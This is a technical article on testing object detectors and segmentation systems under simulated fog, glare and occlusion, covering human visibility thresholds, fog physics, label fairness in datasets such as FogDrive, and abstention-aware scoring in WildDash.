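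Nineteen students in a dark laboratory looked at distorted photographs for 2.5 seconds each and sorted them into 16 categories. The best of 58 networks roughly matched the best student on three distortions, although people still did better on the strongest version of one of them. On the other three, including the stickers, the best network was far ahead. Stronger models have appeared since, so human performance is now even less likely to be the limit of what software can recognise.

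Li and colleagues also tested whether their hardest pictures could be solved at all by training a large network on more than 336,000 pictures with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on the stickers and from 51% to 94% on pictures cut into bent vertical lines. A network trained this way gives testers a second estimate of how much evidence is left in a picture, one that doesn't depend on human eyesight.

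This second ceiling has the same weakness as detectors trained on foggy images, which can guess from the layout of the road. Li and colleagues believe that modern networks get some of their answers from the background. High accuracy after such training therefore shows that the picture still predicts the label, but not that the object is visible.

The right limit on degradation depends on the purpose of the test. A human threshold is reasonable if the developers want to show that their system does no worse than a person looking at the same image. If they want to find faults to repair, they should also test beyond that threshold and treat failures there as information about the system rather than as violations of its requirements.

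### From photographs of cars to street scenes

Neither of the group's two experiments with people included fog, glare or obstacles, and the closest condition they tested was frost. The contrast threshold may not apply to fog, even though fog reduces contrast, because a contrast filter affects near and far objects equally and real fog does not.

The main obstacle is that VIF adds up information over the whole image, so, like the peak signal-to-noise ratio, it barely changes when a distant pedestrian is lost. The experiments avoided this problem because ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, and the question was about that object.

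Measuring the damage inside each object's box would be a better start. *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment* (2024) considers how much compressing a frame reduces the overlap between the detector's box and the true box for each object. *The object detection method aids in image reconstruction evaluation and clinical interpretation* (2024) found that, in knee scans, image quality inside the boxes was a better indicator of detection performance than quality over the whole image. Both papers concern automated systems, so neither shows how degraded an image can be before people miss a pedestrian. Finding that threshold would require an experiment in which people look for particular objects in foggy pictures.

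The results from photographs of cars can't replace such an experiment, because thresholds differ between datasets. Under JPEG compression, people's accuracy dropped at 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.94 on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 photographs are smaller, so they have less detail to lose. The researchers accept that each threshold holds only for one task, kind of image and kind of transformation. Within one dataset, the curves from two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, matched the curve from all of them. This shows that the estimate is stable, but it is only weak evidence about new photographs, because the subsets share many images with each other and with the full set.

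A new experiment would at least require little viewing time. The researchers calculate that 5,000 glimpses of 200 milliseconds take 1,000 seconds, although people also need time to answer.

A brief glimpse makes the comparison with a network fairer, since most networks process an image in a single pass, but it suits a street scene badly because a driver watches the road continuously, sees the pedestrian move, and can look again. *How hard can it be?* (2017) measured how long people needed to decide whether each of 11,540 photographs contained a given kind of object. Factors that may lengthen the search include clutter, the size and position of the objects, and whether something hides them.

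The short exposure could make the human-tolerated range too narrow, because people get so little time, but it could also make the range too wide. If people who see an image for 200 milliseconds find only 60% of distant pedestrians on a clear day, moderate fog may not measurably lower that figure. The range would then include fog in which a driver with time to look would start to miss people. An exposure of a few seconds, as in the experiment with stickers and mosaics, would avoid much of this.

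### Weaker checks beyond the range

Once an image is degraded beyond the range humans tolerate, the tester can no longer insist on the label inherited from the original, but some looser relations between the outputs might still hold. In 2020, Hu and colleagues required a detector to find every object it had found in the original image and no others. Beyond the tolerated range, a tester could drop the first requirement and keep the second, because fog may make detections disappear but should not create new ones.

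This relation catches a real kind of fault. When Hu and colleagues added noise that was invisible by their own measure to a street photograph, the detector YOLO v4 labelled a sign as a traffic light. But it also found a car that it had missed in the original, and the relation wrongly counts that as a false detection too.

A tester can fix this by comparing new detections with the seed image's labels instead of the detector's earlier output. This works only if the labels are complete and the degradation is a simulated effect such as noise or fog, because a generative model may add a realistic car that the labels omit. Even then, the relation can reveal invented objects but not missed ones, so a detector that returns nothing always passes.

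Another candidate concerns the boxes that remain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) reports that the boxes around correctly detected drones overlapped the true positions by about 0.75 on average at every fog level. Fog caused detectors to miss drones, but it hardly moved the remaining boxes, so a box that jumps to another place in fog is suspicious. An obstacle can legitimately move a box. If a lorry hides the left half of a car, a box around the visible half is a sensible answer, unless the labelling rules require a box around the whole car.

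### Should confidence fall as the fog thickens?

Most detectors and classifiers give a confidence score, and intuitively the score should fall as the picture gets worse. *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives a general formula for such a *decreasing* relation. If an output value is t_s for the original and t_q for the altered input, and the tester requires a fall of at least a fraction θ, the size of the violation is

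t_q − t_s × (1 − θ)

Suppose a detector's confidence in the pedestrian is 0.80 in clear weather and the tester sets θ at 10%. The confidence in fog should then be at most 0.72. If it is 0.78, the violation is 0.06.

For a series of increasingly degraded images, *Benchmarking the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks to Common Corruptions* (2022), a study of microscope images of tissue, instead counts the swaps of neighbouring values needed to put the confidences in descending order, then divides by the number of pairs. If five increasingly foggy images get confidences of 0.90, 0.80, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.50, one swap is needed and there are ten pairs, so the error is 0.1.

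The drone study supports the relation on average. As the fog thickened, the detector's confidence fell until its detections dropped below the reporting threshold. Most of the loss came in a narrow band of light to moderate fog. This is a reason to test at many closely spaced densities, since comparing one clear picture with one very foggy picture would not show where the detector stops working.

It is safer to require only that a detector's confidence not rise by more than a small tolerance as the image is degraded. Requiring it to fall at every step would be too strict, because a parked car two metres away is as obvious in thin haze as in sunshine, and a good detector should stay confident.

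Even this fails for some systems, because a degraded picture can be easier for them. In *FogDrive*, a detector trained on fog scored 0.69 in light fog, 0.72 in moderate fog and 0.65 in dense fog. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that many language models that accept images answered some kinds of questions better after the researchers added noise, blur, snow or fog. Shen's method would hide such cases, since it fits curves that can only go down. If a system's accuracy peaks in moderate fog, a rise in confidence there is appropriate, and testing with the relation would produce a false alarm.

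Obstacles cause a more basic problem because they can hide the target. In *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation*, He (2026) placed more and more groceries between a simulated camera and a target, such as a soup can. The target was visible in every scene with 3 groceries in the way, but in only 12% of scenes with 12. The average confidence of the detector Grounding DINO stayed at 0.40. It kept finding other groceries of the same kind, and when the target was heavily hidden, none of its confident boxes was on the target. On real videos, the detector reported something in 99% of the frames in which the tracked object was mostly hidden, and 94% of those detections missed the object.

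Whether this is a fault depends on the request. A detector asked to find a soup can is correct if it finds a different soup can. If one pedestrian steps in front of another, the system should remain just as confident that there is a person on the pavement. The relation makes sense only for the confidence attached to one particular object. He tried to tie the confidence to the target by checking whether the detection was close to the target's last known position, but the obstacle stood in front of the target, so a box around the obstacle passed the check.

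When systems state their confidence in words, it mostly fails to track their accuracy because they are overconfident. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) gave GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus questions about pictures with five strengths of noise, blur or compression, and asked how sure they were. On easy questions, accuracy declined slightly while stated confidence stayed fairly stable and exceeded accuracy at every strength. On hard questions, the gap widened as the pictures got worse. These models are several generations old and the sets were small (36 easy pictures and 29 hard questions), so we can infer little about current systems from the exact gap. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found a similar problem in ordinary classifiers. Adjusting a network's confidence after training, a standard remedy, worked less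 well on shifted data than nearly all the other methods compared.

A system can be right to stay equally confident as an image degrades. According to *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025), benchmarks contain many questions whose answers hardly change under any corruption, such as one about the colour of an object. Testers who include many such questions will find few meaningful violations, so they should choose images in which the degradation threatens the answer.

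At the highest strengths, the three models sometimes refused to answer. Borszukovszki and colleagues regard this as desirable and counted a refusal as neither right nor wrong, with no confidence score. If a series of pictures gives 90%, 85%, 80% and then a refusal, the relation is therefore undefined for the last step. The sensible convention is to rank a refusal below every stated confidence, so that this series passes. A series in which the model refuses in moderate fog but answers with 85% confidence in thick fog then fails, and the tester can detect the problem without a label.

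## How can one work out whether an object is still visible?

The human-tolerated range describes how much change people accept in a whole picture, but in a street scene a tester has to judge each labelled object separately. When a program has added a hazard such as fog, the tester can often calculate whether an object is still visible. To add the fog, the program uses its thickness, the distance to each surface and what stands in front of what, and the same information determines how much of each object remains visible.

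### Fog and the 5% rule

Most synthetic fog comes from a formula named after the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder. For each pixel,

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d)

J is the pixel's value in clear air, I is its value in fog, and A is the brightness of the fog itself, called *atmospheric light*. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d, in metres, or the fog's thickness per metre, β, increases. So fog weakens the light from an object and adds light of its own.

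Subtracting A from both sides gives I − A = t · (J − A). Far away, everything fades to the value A, so an object stands out from the foggy horizon by only t times as much as it would in clear air. The visibility distance V is where that share reaches 5%:

exp(−β · V) = 0.05, so V = ln(20) / β ≈ 3 / β

The difference between two things at the same distance shrinks by the same factor. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 255, a pedestrian in a dark coat has the value 50, the wall just behind has 150, and the fog has 200. With β = 0.06 per metre, V is about 50 m.

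| Distance | Light that gets through (t) | Pedestrian | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 30 m | 17% | 175 | 192 | 17 |
| 50 m | 5% | 193 | 198 | 5 |
| 75 m | 1.1% | 198 | 199 | 1 |
| 100 m | 0.25% | 200 | 200 | 0 |

The difference halves about every 12 m, with no sudden change at 50 m, and the 5% threshold is a convention. People vary in how faint a contrast they can see, and the American Meteorological Society's *Meteorological range* explains that a fixed threshold removes this variation, so that the result depends only on the air. *Meteorological Visibility*, a dictionary entry from the international association of lighthouse authorities (IALA), gives 5% as the agreed value for practical observation and 2% for ideal laboratory conditions. With a 2% threshold, the same fog would have a visibility of 65 m. Automatic weather stations measure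 something slightly different. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes sensors that find how far a beam of light travels through air before it falls to 5% of its strength, which is usually close to the distance at which contrast disappears.

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) defines visibility for a black object of suitable size seen against the horizon sky, and few pedestrians fit that definition. In the example, the pedestrian differs from the wall by 67% of the wall's brightness in clear air. This contrast falls to 5% at about 39 m, which is less than the visibility distance. A tester who keeps every label up to the visibility distance would therefore keep some for pedestrians whose contrast is already below 5%.

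Pale objects disappear at even shorter distances. *Clear2Fog*, the fog simulator used in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, takes its range of fog brightness from more than 2,000 real foggy pictures. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average brightness was about 0.64 in one collection and 0.85 in another. A light grey car can have almost the same brightness as the fog behind it, which makes it hard to distinguish at quite short distances.

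The distance in the formula is also easy to get wrong. Hahner and colleagues point out that driving datasets usually record *depth*, measured straight ahead from the image plane, whereas light travels along the line of sight. A car at a depth of 50 m and 50° to the side of the camera's axis is 78 m away. With β = 0.06, a program that uses depth calculates that 5% of the car's light reaches the camera, when the correct figure is 0.9%.

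For real photographs, the program often has to estimate distances from the picture. On KITTI photographs, only 81% of the distances from *Clear2Fog*'s depth estimator were within 25% of the true value. If the program estimates that a pedestrian 50 m away is at 40 m, it draws too little fog over them. To judge what is visible in that picture, the tester needs the program's estimate, even though it is wrong.

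### Too faint for people, for the sensor or for the file

The distance at which the pedestrian stops being visible depends on which limit the tester applies. People respond to contrast with the surroundings. In the example, a viewer who needs 5% contrast stops seeing the pedestrian at 39 m, and one who needs 2% at 54 m. These figures assume that the pedestrian is large enough in the picture, since small shapes need more contrast to be seen.

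A camera adds random noise, which can hide a faint difference. Suppose the noise in each pixel is typically 2 grey levels. At 75 m the pedestrian differs from the wall by 1 level, so a single pixel can't reliably show which of the two it belongs to. But if the pedestrian covers 100 pixels, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of ten, to 0.2 levels, and the difference becomes detectable. Software can also average over successive frames. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Optical Imaging Limit through Atmospheric Scattering Media*, modelled the whole path from the target through the air, the camera and the processing to the viewer, and compared the model with measurements in a fog chamber and outdoors. Averaging several frames extended the range by a factor of 1.2. Where noise is the limit, averaging four frames halves it and extends the range by ln(2)/β, which is 12 m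 at β = 0.06.

The file format can also hide an object. An ordinary image has 8 bits per colour channel, so each channel can store only 256 values. At 100 m, the formula gives 199.6 for the pedestrian and 199.9 for the wall, and the file stores both as 200. No viewer or network can recover the difference from the stored values. Rounding loses less information where the surface has texture, because pixels then fall on both sides of a rounding boundary and their average still differs slightly because of the object.

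Faint objects are easier for software to detect in synthetic fog than in real fog. A real camera adds noise after the light has passed through the fog, whereas a fog program takes a finished photograph and multiplies everything in it by t, including the noise. At 75 m, noise of 2 levels shrinks to about 0.02, so the pedestrian is as clear relative to the noise as before, and only rounding destroys information. A network could therefore learn to use differences of one or two levels that noise would hide in a real photograph. Adding new noise after the fog would make the test more realistic.

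The calculation also treats pixel values as proportional to light, which is not true of most cameras. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) used a substitute formula to make synthetic images with visibilities of 30 to 80 m because the datasets lacked the photometric parameters of their cameras. Testers working from ordinary image files have the same problem and should treat a calculated limit as accurate to within several metres at best.

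### Glare

Light from a low sun or an oncoming headlight scatters inside the lens and the camera, which brightens part of the picture. This *veiling glare* adds light, like the second term of Koschmieder's formula, but doesn't weaken the light from the object as the first term does. If L is the brightness of the background, D is the difference between background and object, and G is the glare, the contrast falls from D / L to D / (L + G).

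Take the same pedestrian and wall in clear air, and a camera that stores one grey level per unit of light.

| Added glare | Pedestrian | Wall | Difference in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 150 | 100 |
| 100 | 150 | 250 | 100 |
| 150 | 200 | 255 (should be 300) | 55 |
| 205 | 255 | 255 (should be 355) | 0 |

With 100 units of glare, the contrast has dropped from 67% to 40%, but the file still stores the full difference of 100 levels between the wall and the pedestrian, so a program could subtract the glare and lose almost nothing. With more glare, the wall reaches 255, the highest value the file can store, and the difference starts to shrink. Once the pedestrian reaches 255 too, the pixels are *saturated* and the file no longer distinguishes the pedestrian from the wall.

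A shorter exposure postpones this. With a quarter of the exposure time, the last row would become 64 for the pedestrian and 89 for the wall, a difference of 25. Noise then matters more, because the random variation in the arriving light grows with the square root of the amount of light. Four times as much light doubles this noise, while the pedestrian's share stays the same.

The effect depends strongly on where the object is. For human eyes, the Stiles–Holladay formula estimates the veil as

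G = 10 · E / θ²

where E is the light reaching the eye from the glare source, in lux, θ is the angle between the source and the direction of gaze, in degrees, and G is in candelas per square metre. Suppose that at night the road has a brightness of 1, a pedestrian has 0.5 and E is 1. The contrast is 50% without glare, 31% with the headlight 4° away and 14% with it 2° away. A camera lens scatters light in its own pattern, so a driver and a camera in the same car can lose different pedestrians.

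The simplest check on a test image is to count the saturated pixels inside and just around the object's outline. If every pixel there is at 255 in every colour channel, that part of the picture contains no evidence for the label. Unsaturated pixels are weaker evidence that the object is still visible, because a program that adds glare to a finished photograph and then darkens the result to fit the scale can keep details that a real sensor would have lost.

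### Obstacles and the visible fraction

An obstacle removes some of the object's pixels completely and leaves the others untouched, so a count of pixels is more useful than a contrast. In a rendered scene, the tester can obtain the count in three steps:

1. Render the object alone from the same camera position and count its pixels.
2. Render the full scene, with every pixel marked by the object it belongs to, and count the pixels that still belong to the object.
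3. Divide the second count by the first. The result is the *visible fraction*.

If a pedestrian covers 2,000 pixels when rendered alone and 500 when rendered behind a parked van, the visible fraction is 25%. When a tester pastes an obstacle into a real photograph, the pedestrian's outline from the labels can replace the rendering of the pedestrian alone. But that outline normally covers only the parts that were visible in the photograph, so a pedestrian who was already half hidden would count as fully visible before the obstacle is added.

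The visible fraction doesn't measure an object's size or show which part is left. A quarter of a nearby pedestrian may be a head and shoulders, which are easy to recognise, or a strip of coat. A distant pedestrian can be 100% visible and cover only 12 pixels. Glass, fences and bare branches are also difficult to handle, because a renderer that assigns each pixel to one object has to treat a car window as either opaque or absent.

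Driving datasets record visibility in coarser grades.

| Dataset | How it records visibility |
|---|---|
| KITTI | Annotators choose fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown |
| nuScenes | Four bands: 0–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% and 80–100% of the object, counted over all six cameras |
| CityPersons (pedestrians in Cityscapes) | One box around the whole person and one around the visible part, whose areas give a ratio |

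Benchmarks use these grades to decide which objects to include. KITTI's "easy" test includes only fully visible objects at least 40 pixels tall, while its "hard" test also includes largely occluded objects at least 25 pixels tall. The usual CityPersons test includes pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible.

These grades describe the original photograph. They become out of date if a tester adds an obstacle. If a tester adds fog, they stay correct but are useless, because a pedestrian in a white-out still counts as "fully visible" when nothing solid is in the way. Multiplying the visible fraction by the transmission would not fix this, because it gives the same result for a person who is 25% visible at full contrast, and may be obvious, as for a whole person at 25% contrast, who is a pale but complete shape. Testers need to record both the visible fraction and the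 transmission.

### The labels in FogDrive

*FogDrive* contains 133,000 simulated frames, each in a clear version and three foggy ones with visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. All four versions have the same labels, which cover vehicles up to 100 m away, so in the densest fog the labels extend to about twice the visibility.

Its visibility filter doesn't prevent this. A vehicle gets a label only if at least five points from a simulated laser scanner on the car's roof land on it. But the scanner works in clear air and the filter runs once for all four versions, so the filter only checks whether anything solid stands between the car and the vehicle.

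The audit of the filter has the same limit, because the simulator's pixel labels also ignore fog. Of the vehicles that were large enough in the image to be counted, 87.8% had a label. The table gives this share for each distance range and, for comparison, how much of a 100-grey-level difference remains in dense fog at the far end of the range.

| Distance | Vehicles with a label | What is left of 100 grey levels |
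|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 99.9% | 30 |
| 20–40 m | 99.3% | 9 |
| 40–70 m | 91.4% | 1.5 |
| 70–100 m | 72.0% | 0.25 |

The audit also found that 653 of 13,319 labelled boxes contained almost no vehicle pixels because the scanner had a better view than the camera. The scanner sits 2 m above the ground and the front camera 1.2 m, so the scanner can see over a low wall that blocks the camera. About 5% of the labels are therefore an unfair test of the camera, even in clear weather.

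These figures also give a rough idea of how many labels the dense fog makes doubtful. For the four shares to average 87.8%, between 19% and 43% of the vehicles must be in the farthest band. Excluding vehicles without a label, between 15% and 36% are 70 to 100 m away, where dense fog leaves at most 1.5 levels out of 100. The audit estimated distance from apparent size, so some of these may be nearer vehicles that are partly hidden.

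### What the detectors found in dense fog

*FogDrive* trained one copy of the detector YOLOv8 on clear scenes and others on each level of fog, then measured each copy's recall, the share of labelled vehicles it found. It also ran the clear-trained detector on images dehazed with the dark channel prior, a 2009 method that uses a fixed calculation and needs no training.

| Recall | Clear | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
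|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear scenes | 62% | 56% | 44% | 25% |
| Trained on clear scenes, with haze removal | | 61% | 56% | 44% |
| Trained on the same fog | | 64% | 67% | 59% |

In dense fog, the fog-trained detector found nearly as many vehicles as the clear-trained one found in clear weather. That is surprising if up to a third of the labels belong to vehicles that are almost invisible. Part of the explanation must be that the clear-trained detector missed 38% of the vehicles even without fog. Distant vehicles are the most likely to be among those, so the fog hid fewer detectable vehicles than the labels suggest.

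The haze removal provides the cleaner evidence that the foggy pictures held usable information. It is a fixed calculation, so it can't add information that wasn't already in the picture, and it hasn't learned where cars tend to be. Yet it raised the same detector's recall in dense fog from 25% to 44%, and the share of its detections that were correct from 69% to 77%. The foggy pictures therefore held enough information to detect the extra vehicles, so it is fair to count them as misses by the detector trained on clear images.

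The increase from 44% to 59% is harder to interpret, because the fog-trained detector may partly be guessing from the layout of the road. Its 85% precision is evidence against pure guessing, since a detector that put boxes wherever a car might be would often be wrong. Testers could settle this in the simulator by removing a vehicle from the scene, rendering the same fog again and checking whether the detector still reports it.

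The experiment doesn't show that the fog-trained detector can detect vehicles that people cannot see, because no people looked at the pictures. It also doesn't show that the detector found vehicles beyond the visibility distance, since the recall figures cover all distances together. If at least 59% of the labelled vehicles were within 50 m, the detector could have reached its score without finding any farther away. In one of their tests on foggy street photographs, Sakaridis and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring networks separately for each range of distance, ignoring all pixels outside it. They found that training on fog helped most beyond 50 m, but the fog in that comparison was much thinner, with a visibility of about 300 m.

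Even a detector's proven advantage over people might not carry over to a real car. The fog in *FogDrive* scales down any noise in the rendered picture, and the dataset stores its images losslessly, which preserves differences of one or two grey levels that a real camera and video stream might destroy. If a fixed calculation can bring out vehicles for a detector, it can probably do so for a human annotator too, so a fair comparison would show people the contrast-enhanced picture as well as the raw one.

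The researchers explain the best result in the table, the 67% in moderate fog, by arguing that with a visibility of 100 m "no annotated vehicle is lost", while fog flattens the background and makes the vehicles easier to pick out. The effect on the background is plausible and would explain why the fog-trained detector outdid the clear-weather one. But the claim that no vehicle is lost assumes that every object closer than the visibility distance can be seen. In that fog, the dark pedestrian in front of the wall would fall to 5% contrast at 78 m, and a grey car on a grey road could do so at a much shorter distance.

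Another doubt is that half of the scenes take place at night. Koschmieder's formula gives the fog a single brightness, which Sakaridis and colleagues note is generally valid only in daytime. At night, headlights and street lamps light up patches of fog, and a tail light can remain visible long after the car around it has disappeared. The 50 m figure is of little use for judging either effect.

### How other fog studies treat hidden objects

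The other fog datasets in this comparison also keep labels for objects that the fog hides. Foggy Cityscapes (street photographs to which Sakaridis and colleagues added fog), the rendered streets of Hahner and colleagues, and the Waymo pictures in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* all keep their clear-weather labels down to a visibility of 50 m.

Sakaridis and colleagues treated their real foggy photographs differently, perhaps unintentionally. Annotators worked directly from those photographs, so they could outline only what they could see, and the scoring of the pixel maps skipped everything they left unlabelled. A pedestrian completely hidden by fog therefore counts towards the score only in synthetic images, and the same network can score worse on synthetic fog for that reason alone.

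*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* still uses the original KITTI pedestrian labels as ground truth in its thickest fog, where visibility is 30 m. The camera-based detector's average precision, a summary score that combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.43 in clear air to 0.37. Many of the pedestrians it could find were presumably close to the car. The laser-based detector's score fell much further, from 0.45 to 0.20. Laser light has to cross the fog twice, out and back, so at a distance of 30 m the transmission is 5% for the camera and about 0.25% for the scanner.

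That study tests a system that combines both sensors, so a label can be unfair to the camera but fair to the whole system if another sensor still detects the object. In dense fog, *FogDrive*'s laser scanner returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 m, so it could not have made the distant labels fair. Radar could in principle, because its wavelength is about 4 mm and fog droplets are at most about 0.04 mm across, so the waves pass almost undisturbed. *FogDrive* therefore adds no fog to its radar data, but including radar raised the detection score in dense fog only from 0.655 to 0.663.

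Drones in the sky are a harder case, because they are small and the fog soon matches their background. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* applies ten strengths of fog to videos of drones and states that the original boxes "remain valid" at all of them. The boxes do still mark where the drones are in the scene. In one example, a detector trained on clear images loses the drone from the third strength on. According to the caption, the drone is present throughout, but this does not show that any trace of it is left in the pixels.

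The fog in that study is also not tied to real distances, so β can't give a visibility distance in metres. A tester would have to measure the contrast of each drone in the finished picture instead. The program makes the fog thickest in the centre of the picture, where the operators kept the drones. At the greatest strength, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.022 with this fog and 0.114 when the same average amount was spread evenly. The labels were the same in both cases.

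Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, chose the overall fog strength more carefully. Their depth estimates are relative, running from 0 for the nearest point to 1 for the farthest, and they used values of β from 0.4 to 3.6 to avoid "near-complete visibility loss". At 3.6, the most distant points keep 2.7% of their light, so a difference of 100 brightness levels shrinks to about 3. This range helps keep the image as a whole visible, but a pale or tiny drone could still vanish.

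Their results suggest that many of the labels stayed fair. In one video, tracking with the smallest clear-trained detector scored a perfect 1 in clear air and 0 in the thickest fog. With the same detector trained only on foggy pictures, the score was 0.58. The fog-trained detector was probably responding to traces of the drone itself, because open sky has no lanes or parking bays from which to guess a position, and the video came from a different dataset than the training pictures.

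*Fog-FWL* (2026) deliberately labels objects that fog hides. The dataset contains the full signals of a laser scanner, which record how much light returns at each moment after a pulse. For each ray, the researchers took the strongest peak in a reference signal as the position of the surface, then searched the foggy signal for a peak within 30 cm of it. If they found one, they labelled it as the object, and if they found none, they labelled the reference position anyway. These labels suit training software to recover hidden objects, but they would be a poor basis for counting failures. The same search could easily supply a visibility filter, because it already separates rays with a detectable return from rays without one.

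### Comparing the picture with and without the object

A tester who controls the renderer can check fog, glare and obstacles together by rendering the scene twice, once with the object and once without it. The tester applies the same hazard, camera noise and file format to both versions, then compares the two files pixel by pixel.

If the images with and without the pedestrian are identical, no detector can tell them apart, so the label "person" is unfair. If some pixels differ, the image contains a trace of the pedestrian, but the trace may be a smudge that could equally be a bin or a bush. It may even be only a shadow, since removing a pedestrian hidden behind a van also removes any shadow that extends past the van. A difference therefore shows only that the label might be fair.

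A fogged photograph has no version without the pedestrian, so the tester can compare the pedestrian's pixels with those just outside the outline. For the dark pedestrian in fog with β = 0.06, the contrast is above 5% up to 39 m, and the label is probably fair if the pedestrian is large enough. Beyond about 77 m the difference is less than one grey level, and the label is almost certainly unfair. Between those distances calculation isn't enough, and the tester has to ask people whether they can see the pedestrian. *FogDrive* includes the position of every labelled vehicle and a depth image for every camera frame, so anyone could sort its labels this way and recalculate the recall for each group.

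## What is the correct output when an object cannot be seen?

Suppose the fog in the street picture is so thick that the pixels contain no usable trace of the pedestrian on the far pavement. The label "person" is still true of the street, but no system could work it out from the picture, so the tester needs another rule for scoring that spot. One system might report a person there, another might report an empty pavement, and a third might abstain with "cannot tell". The table shows how each output scores under five possible rules.

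| Rule for the hidden pedestrian | "Person" | "Empty pavement" | "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label | passes | fails | fails |
| Delete the label | fails | passes | fails |
| Exclude the region from scoring | not scored | not scored | not scored |
| Accept only abstention | fails | fails | passes |
| Accept the label or abstention | passes | fails | passes |

Most synthetic fog datasets keep the label from the clear image. When the fog completely hides a pedestrian, a system can therefore pass only by reporting a person without any evidence. An output of "cannot tell" is marked wrong, just like "empty pavement", although a car could slow down if it cannot tell whether someone is there and would have no reason to if it judges the pavement empty.

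Deleting the label of an object that cannot be seen turns a correct detection into a false alarm. Suppose fog hides 20 of 100 pedestrians from human viewers, and the tester deletes those 20 labels. Detector A finds 70 of the visible pedestrians and nothing else. Detector B, trained on fog, finds the same 70 and also 10 of the hidden ones. Both find 70 of the 80 remaining labels, but B now has 10 false alarms, and the share of its detections that count as correct falls from 100% to 88%, so the better detector ranks lower. Deletion also makes "empty pavement" the expected output, which is the most dangerous thing a system could report here.

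The tester can avoid both mistakes by excluding the region from scoring. Such a region is called a *don't-care region*, and Cityscapes treats pixels without a usable class this way. The drawback is that a system can report anything there, including a lorry, without penalty. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues point out in *WildDash* that an image consisting entirely of such regions doesn't count.

If the tester accepts only abstention, Detector B fails again, this time for a correct answer. If the tester accepts either the label or abstention, Detector B and the cautious system pass, and the system that reports an empty pavement fails.

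A system can still pass under this rule by guessing, for example by reporting a person in every patch of fog. The tester can expose this with the earlier pair of identical foggy pictures, one made with the pedestrian and one without, because only "cannot tell" passes on both.

### Negative test cases in WildDash

Zendel (2023), in *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, explains that on an ordinary test case, making up an answer can only raise the score compared with admitting failure. Negative test cases are meant to reverse this incentive to guess.

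WildDash, which appeared in 2018, is a benchmark of difficult street photographs taken from dashcam videos around the world. The task is semantic segmentation. Of the 156 benchmark images, 15 are negative test cases, in three groups of five:

- Altered street scenes. One has swapped colour channels, one is black and white, one is upside down, one has inverted colours, and one is cut up and rearranged.
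- Noise and nearly empty pictures. These are a close-up of a white wall, two kinds of reception noise, a black picture with an error message, and the noise of a camera sensor in the dark.
- Scenes outside the task. These are a cloudy sky, a close-up of an anthill, an indoor group photo, an aquarium and a road scene made of toys.

Where a pixel in the 15 images has an unambiguous label, Zendel and colleagues accept either that label or "invalid". They rejected the simplest scoring, which would accept only "invalid" on all 15 images, because the border between ordinary and negative cases is unclear. For example, the task description doesn't cover an upside-down street, but people can still see which pixels are road, and it would be odd to penalise a network for labelling them correctly.

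They then tested one network design with three sets of training photographs. The scores below are mean *intersection over union* (IoU) over all classes. A class's IoU is the number of pixels that both the output and the label assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it.

| Training photographs | All benchmark images | Negative test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, about 3,000 from central Europe | 15.4% | 7.2% |
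| Mapillary Vistas, about 3,000 from around the world | 27.4% | 12.9% |
| Mapillary Vistas, 18,000 from around the world | 29.8% | 27.4% |

Training on six times as many photographs hardly changed the result on the whole benchmark but more than doubled it on the negative cases. With only 15 images, that jump could come from two or three pictures. On upside-down streets, the network labelled the top of the picture as a mixture of road and sky, because it had partly learned where each usually appears. Its confidence was clearly lower on altered and out-of-scope images, so a confidence threshold could have marked much of its output there as invalid.

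A program that answered "invalid" for every pixel would score 100% on the 15 negative cases, far above any of these networks. The same program would score zero on ordinary images, so results on the negative cases are informative only alongside results on ordinary images.

None of the 15 shows an ordinary street with one hidden object. The white wall and the dark sensor noise come closest, since they resemble a white-out and an unlit road, but the whole image is unreadable in both.

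### What WildDash 2 changed

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues, 2022) presented a much larger version. Its benchmark has 776 images, of which 144 (19%, up from 10%) are negative. The new negative cases include views from drones, abstract paintings of driving scenes and an indoor volleyball match.

The task also changed, to *panoptic segmentation*. The system must still give every pixel a class, but it must also separate countable objects, so that two parked cars get two outlines. A predicted outline matches a labelled one if they have the same class and an IoU above 0.5. The score is the *panoptic quality*:

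PQ = (sum of the IoUs of all matched pairs) / (matched pairs + ½ · unmatched predictions + ½ · unmatched labels)

The team labelled whatever it could in the negative images. A system gets credit for each object that matches one of these labels. If it marks pixels as invalid instead, the scoring replaces them with the team's labels, so they count as correct. This adapts a rule from the first WildDash, which accepted either answer, to whole objects.

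In the team's own test, a network trained only on Mapillary Vistas had a PQ of 37.6% on the benchmark and 17.1% on its negative images. Further training on a mixture that included WildDash 2 photographs raised these scores to 42.2% and 21.1%. The three systems on the public WildDash leaderboard have PQs between 28.2% and 32.4% on ordinary images and between 11.2% and 15.1% on negative ones. A system that marked everything invalid should earn nearly full marks on the negative images, so these low scores suggest that the systems seldom abstained.

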